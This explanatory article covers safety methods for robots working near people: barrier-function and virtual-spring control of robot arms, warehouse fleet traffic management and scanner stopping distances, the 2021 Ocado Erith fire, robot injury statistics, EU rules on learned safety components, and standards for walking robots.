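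Some research controllers treat the robots as one team. Three robots that carry a panel together cannot brake independently without bending or dropping it. In *A Control Barrier Function Approach to Human-multi-robot Safe Interaction*, Lippi and Marino therefore use a single number to slow the whole team along its planned path. A barrier condition keeps a safety score above a threshold. The score rises with each robot's distance from the person and falls when the robot and person approach each other.

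Because the score is a sum over all the robots, a distant robot's contribution can offset a near one's. If each robot's contribution were simply its distance, robots at 1, 5 and 5 m would score about the same as three robots at 3.7 m. The threshold has to exclude such cases, and Lippi and Marino cite a proof that a suitable threshold exists. They tested the barrier version in simulation with three arms on mobile bases. A related method in *Human Multi-Robot Safe Interaction* (Marino, 2021) has centralized and distributed versions and also ran on real industrial robots. The robots abandon the task when the method cannot guarantee the person's safety.

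*Safe Human Dual-Robot Interaction Based on Control Barrier Functions and Cooperation Functions* (2024) presents barrier conditions for two arms working together near a person. It divides a centralized controller between the arms without loss of performance, and experiments support the result. Zhang and colleagues note that the method does not account for collisions between the arms.

The clearance two robot arms need depends on whether one computer controls both. *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) describes tests with two Franka arms in a shared space. The target clearance was 5 cm when one computer planned for both arms, and 10 cm when it planned for only one, which had to avoid the other. Both targets were soft constraints, and the tests involved no people.

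### Virtual springs around a table

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, up to two UR5 arms and two people placed blocks together on a small grid, usually about 20 cm apart. The controller computes a virtual spring that pulls each arm towards its next target and others that push it away from people, the table and the other arm, but it has no barrier condition.

The study's calculation requires at least 0.35 m between the arm and the person's hand. In trials with one arm and one person, each longer than a minute, the arm was too close to the hand for between 0.5 and 4.6 seconds, depending on the strength and range of the springs. With the strongest and longest-range springs, the smallest distance averaged 0.30 m. The camera delivered hand positions only ten times a second, and including another 0.1 seconds of reaction time in the calculation would raise the required distance to 0.46 m. The springs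 keep people and arms apart most of the time, but the arm does not meet the separation rule.

Two arms can also get stuck when the spring forces balance, much like robots in a barrier deadlock. The controller detects strong forces that nearly cancel out and gives one arm priority. It chooses an arm close to its target if there is one, and otherwise picks at random, favouring arms that have had priority less often. The chosen arm heads straight for its target, avoiding people but ignoring the other arms, which only keep out of its way.

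No deadlock remained unresolved in any test, including simulations with four arms. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced the chance of getting stuck from as much as 61.2% to zero. The 61.2% is the calculated probability that straight-line paths cross when three arms choose blocks at random, not a measured deadlock rate. Using it as the chance of deadlock assumes that every crossing leads to one. The figure for two arms is 28.4%.

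### Traffic in a warehouse

Large fleets of mobile robots usually rely on three layers. A planner works out the routes, a central traffic manager reserves stretches of floor for one vehicle at a time, and a laser scanner on each vehicle stops it if something is in the way.

Researchers call the planning problem multi-agent path finding. They divide the floor into cells and time into steps, and look for routes on which no two robots are in the same cell at the same step or swap cells between steps. Finding the best set of routes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case.

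Conflict-based search, a common method, first plans each robot's route as if it were alone. If robots A and B would both be at a crossing at step 5, the search creates two alternatives, one barring A from the crossing at that step and one barring B, and replans only the barred robot's route in each. It always examines the set of routes with the lowest total travel time next, so the first conflict-free set it examines is also the best.

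Robots fall behind schedule in practice. If A is due at the crossing at step 5 and B at step 7, a two-step delay to A would bring them there together. The traffic manager therefore enforces the planned order rather than the planned times, and does not release the crossing to B until A has left it. A delay or a lost message then makes robots wait, as with reservations at a road junction. Waiting can still end in deadlock. If four robots each occupy one corner of a block and must move to the next corner, none can go, so the manager has to check for such loops before it releases a cell.

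VDA 5050, an interface developed by German car and machinery associations, lets one traffic manager direct vehicles from different makers. The manager sends each vehicle a route of points and the paths between them. The vehicle may drive only the part the manager has released and treats the rest as a preview. If a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s loses contact with the manager with 10 m of released route left, it drives for about seven more seconds and stops at the last released point.

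VDA 5050 messages coordinate traffic but do not replace the vehicle's own safety system. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers that system. It requires trucks to detect people in their path, usually with a laser scanner certified to performance level d. It also requires extra protection where the gap between a truck and a fixed structure is too narrow for a person to escape.

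The scanner monitors a field in front of the truck, which gets longer as the truck speeds up. If the truck drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 1.4 m to stop. With an allowance of 0.1 m, the field is about 1.5 m long. That protects a person who is standing still. If someone walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s, the truck is still moving at about 1.2 m/s when they meet. To stop in time, it would need a field of 4.2 m, which would keep it from moving much in a busy aisle. Unlike the separation formula for arms, the usual field therefore relies on people to stop or step aside.

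The scanner cannot prevent every collision between trucks either. Two such trucks that meet head-on detect each other when they are 1.5 m apart but need 2.8 m between them to stop. The traffic manager has to prevent that collision, and if it releases the same stretch of floor to both trucks, the scanners only reduce the force of the impact.

### Amazon's fleet and the Ocado fire

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. It also introduced a learned model to coordinate the robots' movements, which it expected to cut their travel time by 10%. Many of these robots carry shelves in areas closed to people. Workers who have to enter, for example to pick up a fallen item, wear a vest with a transmitter that makes nearby robots slow down and avoid them. Other robots, such as Proteus, drive among people.

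Keeping people out does not remove all the danger. At the British online supermarket Ocado, centrally controlled robots drive on top of a grid of stacked storage bins. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London. Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse* quotes the company as saying that a collision between three robots appeared to be the cause.

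About 800 staff left the building before the fire service arrived, and nobody reported an injury, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Around 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Retail Insight Network, but Ocado cancelled thousands of orders. The site was delivering again on 18 July, and Ocado Group (2021) stated on 26 July that the first orders picked on the Erith grid had gone out the week before.

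These accounts do not explain why the central controller let three robots collide, so it is unclear whether the software, a sensor or a mechanical part failed. But the fire shows that a collision in an area without people can endanger everyone in the building. A risk assessment that treats contact between robots only as property damage would miss this danger.

### Injuries

Nobody has a reliable injury rate for collaborative arms or warehouse robots. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and many victims were doing maintenance, often inside the safety fence. Most of these deaths are therefore weak evidence about the risk to people who share a space with a collaborative arm.

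Sanders, Şener and Chen searched American reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and often led to finger amputations. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly led to broken legs and feet. Employers must file these reports only for amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions, and only in states under federal supervision. The reports also omit how many hours the robots ran, so they cannot show whether robots are becoming safer or only more common.

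The figures for Amazon's warehouses are larger, but they do not measure how often robots hit people, because many warehouse injuries are strains from lifting and fast, repetitive work. Amazon reported that its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries than its other warehouses in 2022. The newsroom Reveal had found in internal records that the robotic sites had about 50% more serious injuries from 2016 to 2019. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found fewer severe injuries but more minor ones where Amazon used robots.

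An accident-free record at one plant is weak evidence of safety. If ten arms each run for 4,000 hours in a year without an accident, the plant can conclude with 95% confidence only that accidents happen less than once in 13,000 operating hours. It would need 75 accident-free years at that rate of use to show that they happen less than once in a million hours. Engineers therefore have to rely mostly on the reliability of the parts and on tests of the stopping distance.

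### Learned safety functions under EU law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It covers collaborative arms and autonomous mobile machinery. Van der Zwaan (2026), who works for a company that sells software-testing tools, notes that it extends mandatory safety requirements to software that the old rules covered only indirectly.

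The strictest procedure applies to six categories of product, which manufacturers cannot certify without an assessment by an independent body. A European Parliament summary lists two that concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The regulation also requires such machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, record data about safety-related decisions, and be correctable at any time.

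Suppose a warehouse truck uses a neural network to choose its route, while a conventional certified scanner stops it for people. The network probably does not ensure a safety function, because the scanner stops the truck regardless of the route chosen. Runtime assurance uses the same division of labour. If the network itself detects people and triggers the stop, it ensures a safety function.

It is less clear whether the network is also "self-evolving", because, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, the regulation does not define the term. It could cover only networks that keep learning after delivery, or also the far more common kind that learns during development and then stays fixed. If fixed networks are excluded, the maker of a truck that uses one could avoid the outside assessment that is mandatory for this category, but if they are included, almost every person detector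 that uses machine learning and stops a machine would need that assessment.

### Walking robots

The usual backup for arms and trucks is to stop, which leaves them stable. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall. A 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 530 J when it falls, more than 300 times the limit for contact with the chest. If it is 1.7 m tall, it could also hit someone well outside the reach of its arms.

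Existing standards do not cover this hazard in factories. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. IEEE (2025) adds that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. By mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which must go through further rounds of comments and voting. Novanta, a motion-control company that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. A separate ISO working draft covers other industrial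 mobile robots and excludes trucks and machines that balance actively.

Some factories already use walking robots. Until the standard is published, these robots need their own risk assessment. The simplest precaution is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach or fall.
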